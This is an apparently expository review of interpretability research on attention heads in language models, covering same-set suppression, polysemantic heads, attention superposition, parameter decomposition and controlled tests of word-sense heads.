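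Virtual weights are sometimes informative. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to the fragments from which the model builds Chinese characters. But Turner and colleagues conclude that a large weight is "not guaranteed to be helpful or even effective". Their warning applies to the match between a multiple-choice query and a sentiment key, because those two features never occur together. The similarity of the keys shows what the head would do if the two features did occur together. Passages where a matching query feature and key feature are both active provide stronger evidence.

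### Why "relevant content" is hard to test

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one function, but they say they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, all of which fit the pattern, and didn't survey the head systematically.

The more serious problem is that their description is too vague to test. For an induction head, a program can find every earlier copy of the current token and check whether the head attends to the token that followed it. No such program exists for "relevant content". A reader who already knows where the head attended can usually find some sense in which those words were relevant, so hardly any example could count against the description. With a more precise description, Luger and colleagues could search every example in the dataset for cases that don't fit, or have another model do it.

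Part of the description does lead to a prediction. If the head relies on marks that earlier layers have placed on the relevant content, the information that determines what is relevant must be available by the time the model processes that content. When a multiple-choice question puts the options first and the question last, earlier layers can't mark the relevant option, because a token's vector never includes information from later tokens.

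*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports this experiment on Llama 3 models, using three combinations of model and task in which accuracy was above 90% whether the question came first or last. For each position of the question, the post lists the heads with the largest direct effects on the correct answer, which together made up 80% of the total. The two lists were nearly identical, with the same top heads in the same order. This suggests that these models don't rely mainly on a "correct answer" mark, since the options can't carry such a mark when the question comes last.

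The post acknowledges that the same heads could use a mark when one is available and something else when it isn't. It also covers only direct effects and one family of models. Kamath and colleagues' steering experiment shows that the mark does affect Haiku's answers when the question comes first, so the two results are compatible. But the reordered prompts, with the question last, would be a good test for the Haiku head. If it still attended to the right option, "attends to content already marked as relevant" would be too narrow a description, and the head would have to compare the question with the option in some other way.

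### Countries and cities that don't belong to them

Luger and colleagues found a precise rule that the other head follows in controlled sentences, but they couldn't fit the rule to much of its ordinary behaviour. The tokens that send and receive the most attention were mainly places, with some people and teams. In one passage the head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for. A head that links teams to their players should have done the opposite.

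They explored this by writing sentences in which one item didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi didn't. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

For a larger test, they generated 185 sentences that each name five cities and claim that all five are in a certain country, although one is in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. If the head's attention did not depend on where the cities are, the foreign city would get the most attention about 20% of the time.

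These sentences alone don't show whether the head compares each city with the country at the end of the sentence or attends to whichever item stands out in a list. The foreign city differs from both the country and the other four cities. A sentence such as "Paris, Lyon, Nice, Lille and Munich are all cities in Germany" would distinguish these explanations. A head that attends to the odd item should still attend to Munich, while a head that compares each city with the country should attend more to the French cities.

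Luger and colleagues also found evidence for the comparison with the country in phrases that contain no list. They computed the head's query for each country in the phrase "The country X" and its key for each city in "The city X is well known". They subtracted the average country query from each country's query, which removes what countries have in common, and did the same for the city keys. They then took the cosine between every country query and every city key.

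| What they compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| A country and its own cities in the residual stream, before the head's weights act | +0.17 |

The representations of a country and its cities are slightly similar before the head acts on them. The head's query and key weights reverse this, so a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities. This lowers the attention scores for those cities and leaves the scores for foreign cities roughly unchanged, which is why Luger and colleagues call the behaviour same-set suppression.

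Softmax then turns suppression of some cities into attention to another. Suppose all five cities would otherwise have equal scores, and the head lowers the scores of the four that belong by 3. Each of those four then gets about 0.05 times as much attention as the foreign city. The foreign city receives about 83% of the attention that goes to cities, even though its own score hasn't changed.

This mechanism involves only the QK circuit, so the name "same-set suppression" describes where the head attends but not what it writes. The mechanism also differs from copy suppression in GPT-2 small, where head 10.7 attends to a matching word and lowers that word's logit.

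Kamath and colleagues had earlier found heads in the same model whose attention depends on a mismatch, and had traced what those heads write. They asked the model to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. "Concordance heads" attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour fitted the fruit, and "discordance heads" did so when it didn't, as with a red banana. The discordance heads wrote features for discordant statements, which led to the answer "No". When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both kinds of head, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same-set head might contribute to similar checks on places, but showing this would require tracing its output too.

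### Why the head attends to "a"

The first section illustrated the swap test with a passage about a trip to Zambia, which came from this head's ordinary examples. The head attended strongly from "Ivory" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". "Ivory" fits a head for places, but "a" isn't a place name and has no obvious connection with Ivory Coast.

QK attribution showed that the largest contribution to the score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The context matters on the query side too, because the model hasn't yet processed "Coast" when it reaches "Ivory". The earlier text about Africa probably helps to activate the Ivory Coast feature.

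Luger and colleagues then looked for the source of the Zambia feature. The only earlier token connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They searched for heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the Zambia features that the later head reads. Researchers call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output affects the later head's keys. Induction heads also depend on K-composition.

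The article "a" therefore serves mainly as a place where the model has stored something. Other nearby words could presumably serve as well, and the passage doesn't show why the earlier head used this one.

The attribution doesn't fully agree with the cosines. On average, a country's query had almost no relation to the keys of foreign cities, yet the pair of Ivory Coast and Zambia features raised the score. One possible reason is that the cosines leave out whatever all countries or all cities share, while a feature's direction can include it. A general attraction between places would then appear in the attribution but not in the cosines. Averaging can also hide particular pairs of countries and foreign cities that do attract each other.

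### Choosing which word to replace

The simplest swap would have replaced "a" with another small word. If the attention had stayed high, that would have shown that the head doesn't need the token "a". But the result would also have fitted several explanations, including a head that attends to that position for grammatical reasons, and it would not have suggested any connection to Zambia.

A fall in attention would have been harder to interpret. The later head might respond to "a" itself, or the earlier head might have stopped attending from the new word to "chikumbuso", so that the Zambia features never reached that position. In the second case, the word would affect the later head only indirectly, through the earlier one. Measuring whether the Zambia features were still present after the swap would distinguish the two explanations, but only a researcher who already suspected those features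 would think to measure them.

When Luger and colleagues instead replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" or "Lusaka", the attention to "a" nearly disappeared. It stayed higher with most of the other 51 African countries (median 0.27). This supports the rule, since Zambia and its capital are related to the Zambia features at the key.

A researcher who had picked one replacement at random would probably have reached the wrong conclusion. Zambia was only one of the 52 other African countries to choose from. A typical choice would have lowered the attention from 0.87 to about 0.27, which would have suggested that the head responds specifically to "Ivory Coast". The result is informative because it compares Zambia with all the other countries. The attribution and the sentences about cities had already suggested this comparison to Luger and colleagues.

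Even so, the rule doesn't explain why Ivory Coast gets about three times the median weight. All the replacements are foreign to a passage about Zambia, so same-set suppression alone should give them similar weights. Some of the difference could come from how the model splits each name into tokens or how strongly it represents each country. It could also come from selection, because the original passage was among the head's strong examples, and almost any change to an extreme case tends to make it less extreme.

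Replacing "chikumbuso" with the name of an Ivorian charity would test the rest of the explanation. The earlier head should then write features for Ivory Coast at "a", and the attention pattern should reverse.

| Country at the query | With the Zambian charity | With an Ivorian charity |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 (measured) | Low (predicted) |
| Zambia | 0.08 (measured) | Higher (predicted) |

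This test uses the two-by-two design from the first section, except that the second word changed is neither the attending word nor the attended one. The test works only if the model knows the Ivorian charity. Removing the Zambia features from "a" only in the later head's key input, as Kamath and colleagues did with features for the names of aunts, would avoid that problem.

A method from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, shows how much a useful contrast depends on an idea about what to vary. The method pairs each query $q$ with one key that matches it on a chosen property, $k^+$, and one that doesn't, $k^-$, while holding other properties fixed. It then computes

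$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\right].$$

Anything that doesn't depend on the match cancels out. Standard matrix methods then extract from $\Delta C$ the directions in the query and key spaces that represent the property. Lee and colleagues tested this method on small attention heads trained on data with known properties. The method recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties separate.

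For the same-set head, the matching pairs could be countries with their own cities, and the other pairs countries with foreign cities. But someone has to choose those pairs, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a "human-defined" notion of a feature, which may not correspond to the units the model uses. If someone had chosen pairs to contrast teams and players, the method might have revealed little in this head, or only part of the pattern.

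### Ordinary text that the rule doesn't cover

When Luger and colleagues returned to the head's ordinary examples with the rule in mind, many still didn't clearly fit it. Some weren't about places. In others, the head attended between places that were all in the same region, with no odd one out. Many more needed further study to tell whether they fit. They conclude that same-set suppression is real but only part of what the head does, even with places.

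The 98% therefore describes sentences written to isolate the rule, and nobody has measured how much of the head's attention in ordinary text the rule explains. It's also unclear what counts as a set. The examples involve a country, a continent and a sports club. Ivory Coast and Zambia are different countries on the same continent, and the head treated them as different. Unless the rule specifies which grouping applies, a reader can choose the one that fits after seeing where the head attended, much as with "relevant content".

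Luger and colleagues also note that the head attended to the item that didn't belong in the city sentences, but from the item that didn't belong in the Zambia passage. A rule about pairs covers both cases, because the head attends less when the two places belong together. A name such as "odd-one-out head" would fit only the city sentences.

### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains one attention score at a time, but attention weights depend on every score in the text. A head could attend to A when it is present, and otherwise to B, by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues note that they could not have seen such a priority because they studied single pairs of positions, and they would like to know how often heads work this way.

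Suppose A scores 6, B scores 3, and ten other tokens each score 0. The exponentiated scores are about 403 for A, 20 for B and 1 for each of the others.

| Text | Score for B | Attention weight on A | Attention weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B present | 3 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Only B present | 3 | – | 0.67 |

The attribution for B is the same in both texts because its score doesn't change, but its attention weight rises from 0.05 to 0.67 when A is absent. Swapping B for another word while A is present would have almost no effect, so a researcher might conclude that the head ignores B. Swapping B after removing A would show that the head does attend to B.

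In the city sentences, the same-set head attends to the foreign city largely because the other cities score low, so an attribution for the foreign city alone could miss the main reason for the attention. The experiment with 185 sentences revealed the pattern because it compared all five cities at once.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for competition of this kind in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and tried to describe each feature with rules about pairs of tokens. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" might promote "English", but if the city is Montreal, a different rule, which they call an absence rule, should suppress "English". To find absence rules, they took the key feature that most strongly promotes an output feature and the query feature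 that attends to it most. They then checked whether the same query gives an even higher score to a distractor, another key that works against the output feature.

Friedman and colleagues found at least one such distractor for most of the features they could describe with simple promoting rules. Even in the first layer, absence rules appeared in more than a quarter of features. A distractor in the weights matters only when it occurs in the text, so competition doesn't necessarily decide a quarter of the head's behaviour. They found a distractor in a small but significant number of the passages containing the promoting pair, and those passages tended to have lower activations.

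This is also why, as Friedman and colleagues argue, a reader won't readily find absence rules by studying strong examples. A passage with an effective distractor has a low activation, so it isn't among the strong examples. To find the distractor, the researcher has to look for passages where the promoting pair is present but the feature is weak, or add candidate words to a strong example and see which ones reduce the activation.

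## Heads with several jobs and jobs spread over several heads

Competition between positions can hide a head's rule, but looking for a rule assumes that the head has only one. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 follows at least three. Earlier work had identified it as one of the heads that measure the width of the current line, which helps the model decide where to break the line. Luger and colleagues looked at this line-width head on ordinary text and found two more behaviours.

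### Years, split words and line breaks

| Text | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| A year such as 1776, which Haiku's tokenizer splits into "1" and "776" | "776" | "1" |
| A long word such as "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | "ability" | "interpret" |
| Two line breaks | The later one | The earlier one |

Only the last row involves line width, which the head computes with help from heads in the previous layer that count characters. Judging by the tokens alone, the head seems to have three jobs. But tokens that look different can produce similar queries and keys, so the head might be doing one job on all of them. To check, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs with the largest output norm and ran PCA separately on the head's queries, keys and outputs. They labelled each pair using a simple rule about its tokens, fixed without looking at the PCA. The behaviours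 formed separate clusters in all three plots, and few of the passages they read fit none of the three behaviours.

That is good evidence that the head is polysemantic. A more direct test would be to build three heads, each doing one of the jobs, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this test but haven't run it.

Even with the three jobs known, the rule for one of them was incomplete. For individual years, QK attribution paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, so the rule seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then changed only the year in a prompt and found that the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years. The examples and attributions had not shown this limit, and nobody has explained it.

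A few random swaps would probably have missed it too. Only 13 of the 1,000 years lie above the limit, so a researcher who tried 50 years at random would have about an even chance of missing all 13. The sweep succeeded because there were few enough possible replacements to try them all. But it used a single prompt, so it doesn't show whether the head needs a year or only a "1" followed by a suitable number, as in "1776 bolts".

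### The same token with different jobs

Researchers had described a messier case in 2023, head 1.4 of attn-only-4l, a small model with four attention layers and no MLP layers. In one kind of prompt, the head acted as an induction head at some positions and attended to the last few tokens at others. To find out what else it did, they collected about five million of its attention patterns, one for each position in 5,000 passages of web text and code. A program assigned a pattern to a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention.

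Attending to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour. Inactivity, in which the head attended to the markers at the start and end of a text, was second, and patterns that fitted no category were third. For two tokens common in code, a line break followed by three spaces and a line break followed by seven, about 87% of patterns fitted no category. The researchers thought that in most of these the head was attending to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

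They then wrote prompts with an obvious next token for three of the behaviours. At the position where the head showed the behaviour, they replaced its attention pattern so that the head attended only to the start marker.

| Behaviour | Right token ranked first, intact | Right token ranked first, ablated | Its probability, intact | Its probability, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
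| Attending to a deeper indentation | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The same replacement at other positions had little effect, so the head's contribution comes from its behaviour at that one position. The researchers designed the prompts to bring out the behaviours, and the induction prompts used only three pairs of tokens, so the prompts don't show how often each job matters in ordinary text.

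Head 1.4 is harder to name than the line-width head. The line-width head attends from different kinds of token for its different jobs, so a reader can mostly tell the jobs apart by looking at the tokens. Head 1.4 can attend from the same line break and spaces in two programs, but do induction in one and attend to deeper indentation in the other. A list of the tokens it attends from would not separate these two jobs, because which one it does depends on the context.

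### Why a head can hold several jobs alone

Suppose a neuron in an MLP layer responds both to Korean text and to academic citations. A neuron writes a single direction, scaled by its activation. If the direction is (1, 1) and the activation is 3, it writes (3, 3) in both cases, so its output doesn't show which of the two occurred. Later parts of the model can separate the two cases only by combining this output with that of other neurons, which respond to only one of them or to a different mixture. This arrangement, in which a group of neurons represents more features than it has neurons, is called superposition.

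An attention head can write in many directions, often 64 or 128. Suppose the line-width head wrote (3, 0) for a year and (0, 3) for a split word. A later component could then detect years by reading only the first number, or split words by reading only the second, without needing any other head. Luger and colleagues therefore point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, while a neuron can't. They haven't determined whether the line-width head's polysemanticity involves superposition.

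Three short descriptions, each giving a condition and an output, would completely name the line-width head if there were no superposition. If there is superposition, some of those descriptions would apply only to a group of heads acting together.

### The search for a job that no single head does

Luger and colleagues suspect that some jobs belong to groups of heads in this way, but in May 2026 they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The heads that break lines in Haiku don't qualify, because each can be understood separately.

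*Progress on Attention*, an earlier and deliberately informal Anthropic note by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, sounds more confident. It reports "significant evidence of attention superposition" in an 18-layer model. They trained a multi-token transcoder, a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer. Each feature reads one direction at earlier positions, moves the result to the current position using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes one direction there. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

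This comparison shows that features drawing on several heads describe the layer more compactly, but not that any particular job is spread over several heads. A mixture of patterns is also more flexible than a single pattern, especially since the weights can be negative, so it might fit somewhat better even if each job were done by a single head. Jermyn and colleagues treat the result as moderate support, which is consistent with the lack of a confirmed case.

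He, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a more concrete candidate in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They also trained a replacement for attention layers, and about 25% of its learned units corresponded to several of the original heads. One such unit, which predicts "you" when an earlier phrase containing that word is repeated, draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. But both are induction heads that can be understood separately, so the unit doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard. The paper also counts polysemantic heads as evidence for superposition, although a head can have several jobs without sharing any of them with other heads.

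Small artificial models have not settled the question either. Anthropic built early examples from skip-trigrams, rules such as "keep … in" being followed by "mind". According to *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a two-head version had a simple solution. One head made the predicted word more likely, and the other cancelled this effect when the earlier token was the wrong one. Each head had a clear job, so the result looked more like two simple rules combined into a complicated one than a single job spread over both heads.

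Another toy model shows why a task alone may not determine who does what. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), three heads contribute to each of three features, and the output depends only on the total

$$w_j = \sum_{h=1}^{3} c_{hj},$$

where $c_{hj}$ is what head $h$ contributes to feature $j$. If the best total is 6, one head can supply all of it or each head can supply 2, and the predictions are identical. Ablation would give very different results, since removing a head would cost 6 or nothing in the first case and 2 in the second. Training from small random weights concentrated each feature in one head. That favours naming single heads, but this model had as many heads as features and so little reason to share them.

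No later work seems to have confirmed a case of attention superposition in a real language model as of early October 2026.

### One prompt and two different facts

A head can also change what it responds to while every word of the prompt stays the same. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) with simple graphs, sets of points joined by arrows. Each prompt gave three numbered facts, such as "Fact 1: Perepoda -> Botageto is present", then asked whether the arrow in Fact 1, or in Fact 2, was present.

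To change the task without changing the words, they averaged the running vectors on prompts with questions about Fact 2 and subtracted the average for prompts with questions about Fact 1. In these prompts, the two facts were either both present or both absent, so the right answer was the same for both questions and the difference is unlikely to simply encode an answer. They added this difference, the task vector, before layer 12, from the fact number in the question to the end of the prompt, when the written question was about Fact 1, and subtracted it when the question was about Fact 2.

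Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B then answered the other question. Each model switched its answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers, and stayed correct on all 512 where the answers agreed. Random changes of the same size did not alter any answers.

Mohapatra and Bassett tested two heads in each model. They changed one fact at a time from absent to present and measured the average squared change in each head's output at the end of the prompt. They ran this token swap test once without the task vector and once with it. The written question was always about Fact 1.

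| Head | Response to Fact 1, before → after | Response to Fact 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 26.9 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma 32.7 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen 24.17 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen 32.13 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

A researcher who ran the swaps only on the unedited model would conclude that all four heads respond to Fact 1, but the same swaps after the edit would point to Fact 2.

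These heads may each have only one job, though. When the question is about Fact 1, only changing that fact changes the right answer. A head that carried the answer, or whichever fact the question asks for, would therefore show the same switch. The switch was also widespread, which fits this reading. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the median head in the last nine layers scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. "Carries the requested fact" might describe many of these heads in both conditions.

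Mohapatra and Bassett followed two heads in each model, and neither had much effect on the new answer by itself. Restoring one head at a time to its earlier output, with the task vector left in place, reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the change in the margin between the two answers.

They also asked whether the task changes how one head affects another. For each prompt, they shifted the output of the earlier head in the table in two directions and recorded the effects on the later one. If $\mathbf{a}_k$ is the resulting difference in the earlier head's output and $\mathbf{b}_k$ the difference in the later head's, the response map is

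$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{\mathbf{b}_k\,\mathbf{a}_k^{\top}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_k\rVert^2}.$$

Each prompt had one map from before the edit and one from after it. Mohapatra and Bassett then replaced the earlier head's output with its output from a prompt that differed in one fact. If this changed the earlier head's output by $\mathbf{d}$, the map predicted that the later head's output would change by $M\mathbf{d}$.

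| Mean squared error of the prediction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Map from the same condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Predicting no change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |

Using the map from the right condition instead of the average reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen. In Qwen, even the right map had only about a fifth less error than predicting no change, so a linear map describes this pair of heads poorly. Each map was also tested on the prompt it came from, so the gains show that the two conditions differ, but not that the maps can predict a head's effects in new text.

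If the result in Gemma holds more widely, we can't assume that an indirect effect measured in one task also occurs in another. A name such as "raises the later head's response to Fact 1" would need to include the task as well as the two heads.

### Dividing the weights instead of the heads

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, drop the head as the unit of analysis. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), they divide the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into small pieces. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

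$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece takes the dot product of its input with one vector, $V_c$, and writes another vector, $U_c$, scaled by the result. Many sets of pieces would add up to the same matrix, so training has to select a useful set. It favours sets in which only a few pieces are necessary for any given token. The model must also still work when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is removed, and training searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

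The pieces can cross heads because a layer stores the query weights of all its heads in one large matrix, and the same is true of the key weights. Each $U_c$ therefore has a slice for every head. Leaving aside scaling and the rotation that encodes position, query piece $a$ and key piece $b$ add this amount to the attention score in head $h$:

$$(V_a\cdot x_i)\,(V_b\cdot x_j)\,(U_a^h\cdot U_b^h)$$

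The first two factors measure how active the pieces are at the two positions. Only the last factor depends on the head. If the activations are 2 and 3, and the last factor is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 0.6 to the second's.

In the model's second attention layer, every query and key piece spans more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the heads share work, since a piece could have weights in a head without doing anything useful there. They found stronger evidence in how the layer attends to the previous token. One head puts about 60% of its attention on that token and would normally be called a previous token head, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. One pair of pieces, active on nearly every token, favours recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing its query piece sharply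 reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) seems to conflict with this, since it found exactly one head with an extreme preference for the previous token in each of three small models. Both findings can be true if "previous token head" names the head that does the largest share of a job other heads also do. In Goodfire's model, the OV circuits of the heads that share this job read mostly different parts of the running vector, so each head may be copying different information from the same recent tokens.

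Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "superposition" for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over. They haven't shown that here, so they don't use the term.

### A detector for "it is"

The most useful example for naming is a query piece and a key piece in the same layer. The query piece is active on linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains", and the key piece is active on the word "it". Their interaction is strongest in one head, weaker in a second and almost absent in the others.

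The pair's contribution is a product, so it is zero unless both words are present. The table uses invented activations of 2 for the verb and 3 for "it", and a factor of 0.5 for the head.

| Earlier word | Current word "is" | Current word "fell" |
|---|---|---|
| it | 3 | 0 |
| she | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is 3, the same pattern as the head in the first section that responded only to "dollars" in Chicago, so swapping only one word would again be misleading. The pair depends on a relation between two words, even though each piece is close to lexical.

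Bushnaq and colleagues found the relation by comparing the query piece's activation with its causal importance, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how much the model's output depends on the piece at a given token. The activation is high on most linking verbs, but the piece was usually important only when the verb followed "it", "there" or "here", and usually unimportant after "she", "he" or "they". A reader who saw only the strongest activations would name the piece "linking verbs" and miss this construction, which is visible in a list based on importance. The measures differ because an active query changes little unless a matching key is present.

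A second key piece explains the cases with "there" and "here". It is active on both words and on "it", and it works with the same query piece to pick out phrases such as "There is" and "Here are". The query piece is therefore part of two overlapping detectors and isn't specific to one construction.

Even the pair for "it" only approximates a grammatical construction. In "It is raining", the word "it" refers to nothing, while in "It is mine" it refers to an object, and the pair responds to both. Bushnaq and colleagues also call the pair "overzealous", because a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A sentence such as "She dropped it because the handle is loose" would test this directly, because "it" is not the subject of "is". If the pair responded strongly, "an earlier 'it' and a linking verb now" would be a more accurate name than "it is".

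The method also has limits. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't desirable, but the result means that the unnecessary pieces are removable only in combinations that a fairly short search would find. Naming the pieces from examples is still a problem too. A language model that labelled them this way missed that two query pieces are mostly active just after the first token of a text.

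### Smaller units and the behaviours they split

Other methods look for better units in an attention layer's output. Kissane and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small that split this output into features, which can combine several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained similar dictionaries and found the features broadly interpretable. But these dictionaries start from the layer's output, so they can't explain why the heads attended where they did.

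He and colleagues trained a replacement layer, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, that learns its own attention patterns. It replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, at most 64 of which are active at a token. Each unit writes a single direction, so its activity at a position is one number, and its strongest examples can be ranked as simply as a neuron's. That number also splits exactly into contributions from earlier positions. Automatic labels described the units better than they described ordinary dictionary features in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no clear difference in the rest.

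The units are much more specific than heads. He et al. list separate units for induction that leads to "ve", to last names and to abbreviations, and another for induction in Italian. Luger et al. object that this may divide one behaviour into many. An induction head can copy almost any token, so its OV circuit has to write in many directions. A method that allows each unit only one direction must represent that head with many units, even if the head follows a single rule. Someone reading the labels would learn about specific cases such as last names but could miss the general rule of copying whatever followed the current token earlier in the text.

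Grouping the units again could recover the rule. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the features in their transcoder by which heads the features used, and those involved in induction formed clear clusters. The group sizes varied smoothly, with no natural boundary between narrow and broad jobs, although the researchers had expected many small groups for narrow rules and a few large ones for broad copying. How finely to divide a layer would then be partly the researcher's choice.

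Parameter decomposition avoids one form of splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas larger dictionaries for the MLP layers kept yielding more features. But a matrix that writes in 64 independent directions needs at least 64 rank-one pieces, so a head that copies many kinds of token would still appear as many pieces until someone grouped them. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for this but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the pieces separately.

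A head's attention pattern may be harder to divide than its output. He and colleagues restricted each unit's output to one direction, but their replacement layer worked markedly worse when they gave the QK circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads had. They kept the original number of dimensions and made groups of 64 units share a QK circuit. The units in some groups had related functions, while those in other groups had no clear connection.

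Luger and colleagues suggest trying these methods on a few early heads that researchers already understand. The line-width head would be a good test, because a successful method should find separate parts for years, split words and line breaks, and the part for years should stop at 1986.

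## Role claims put to controlled tests: word senses, puzzle digits and arithmetic

Even if a layer were divided into better units than heads, the names given to those units would still need checking. A good check changes the text or the model in a way that could disprove a claim about what the unit does. Researchers have recently run such checks on heads that seemed to separate word senses, enforce the rules of a puzzle, or carry a request such as "find the largest".

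### Attending from "lamb" to "marinated"

"Lamb" means meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". For the model's vector at "lamb" to differ between the two sentences, some head has to bring it information about the adjective. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for such heads in the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training. Sentence pairs like this are useful for finding them because the word the head attends from stays the same while its context changes.

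The researchers used 504 pairs of sentences for which people had rated, from 1 to 5, how closely related the two uses of an ambiguous noun are. For each pair, they measured the cosine distance between each model's two vectors for the noun, then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in the human ratings that these distances explain. $R^2$ was 0.15 for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, and 0.524 for the one with 410 million, compared with 0.64 for human raters.

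To find the heads responsible, they recorded how much each head attended from the noun to the cue ("marinated" or "friendly") at 154 points in the small model's training and 20 in the larger model's. They looked for heads whose attention rose along with $R^2$. In the 14M model, which has 24 heads, the best candidates were heads 3.1 and 3.2 (layer and head numbers both start at one here). By the end of training, head 3.2 gave the cue an average attention weight of 0.76. The 410M model, which has 384 heads, had more candidates, most of them in its first few layers.

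A simultaneous rise in a head's attention and $R^2$ is weak evidence of the head's role, because many abilities develop at the same stage of training. Changes in certain heads' attention accounted for up to 77% of the variation in $R^2$ over training, but in the 14M model the logarithm of the training step alone accounted for about 85%. In nine further training runs of that model, Rivière and Trott found that its preference for "wooden beam" over "beam wooden" also changed sharply at about the same steps. The search therefore identifies candidate heads, and any names for them have to be based on the controls.

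### Three controls on the word-sense heads

In the original sentences, the cue always comes right before the noun, so a previous token head would also attend from "lamb" to "marinated". For the first control, Rivière and Trott took each head's attention from the noun to the cue and subtracted the head's average attention from each token to the one before it. If head 3.2's average were 0.70 (an invented figure), subtracting it from the head's 0.76 attention to the cue would leave only 0.06.

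Both heads in the 14M model passed this control at some point in training, but only head 3.2 still passed at the end of training. A head that attends equally to all previous tokens would fail, but one that attends more to previous tokens with a lot of content could still pass. In "She liked the marinated lamb", such a head would attend less from "marinated" to "the" than from "lamb" to "marinated", and so would pass.

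The second control separated the cue from the noun with a phrase that adds little meaning, as in "marinated sort of lamb". Head 3.2 then attended mainly to "of", as a previous token head would, while head 3.1 still attended to the cue. So neither head passed both controls at the end of training, and if a researcher had run only one, the choice of control would have determined which head they kept.

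The third control changed the cue's part of speech. A verb determines the meaning of "case" in "He filed the case" and "He polished the case", while a noun determines the meaning of "broken" in "The promise was broken" and "The glass was broken". In the 14M model, the heads that attended to verb cues were almost entirely different from those that attended to noun cues, and neither group overlapped much with the original candidates.

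This control changes more than the part of speech, because it also puts "the" or "was" between the cue and the ambiguous word. That alone would have made head 3.2 fail. The failure of head 3.1 is more informative, since it still worked with two extra words in the second control.

| Control | 14M candidates that passed at the end of training | Examples of heads that passed in the 410M model |
|---|---|---|
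| Subtract ordinary attention to the previous token | 3.2 | 1.11, 1.14, 6.5, 23.8 (11 in all) |
| Insert "sort of" or a similar phrase | 3.1 | 1.7, 1.14, 6.4, 24.8 |
| Change the cue's part of speech | None | 1.7, 1.14, 4.7, 6.10 |

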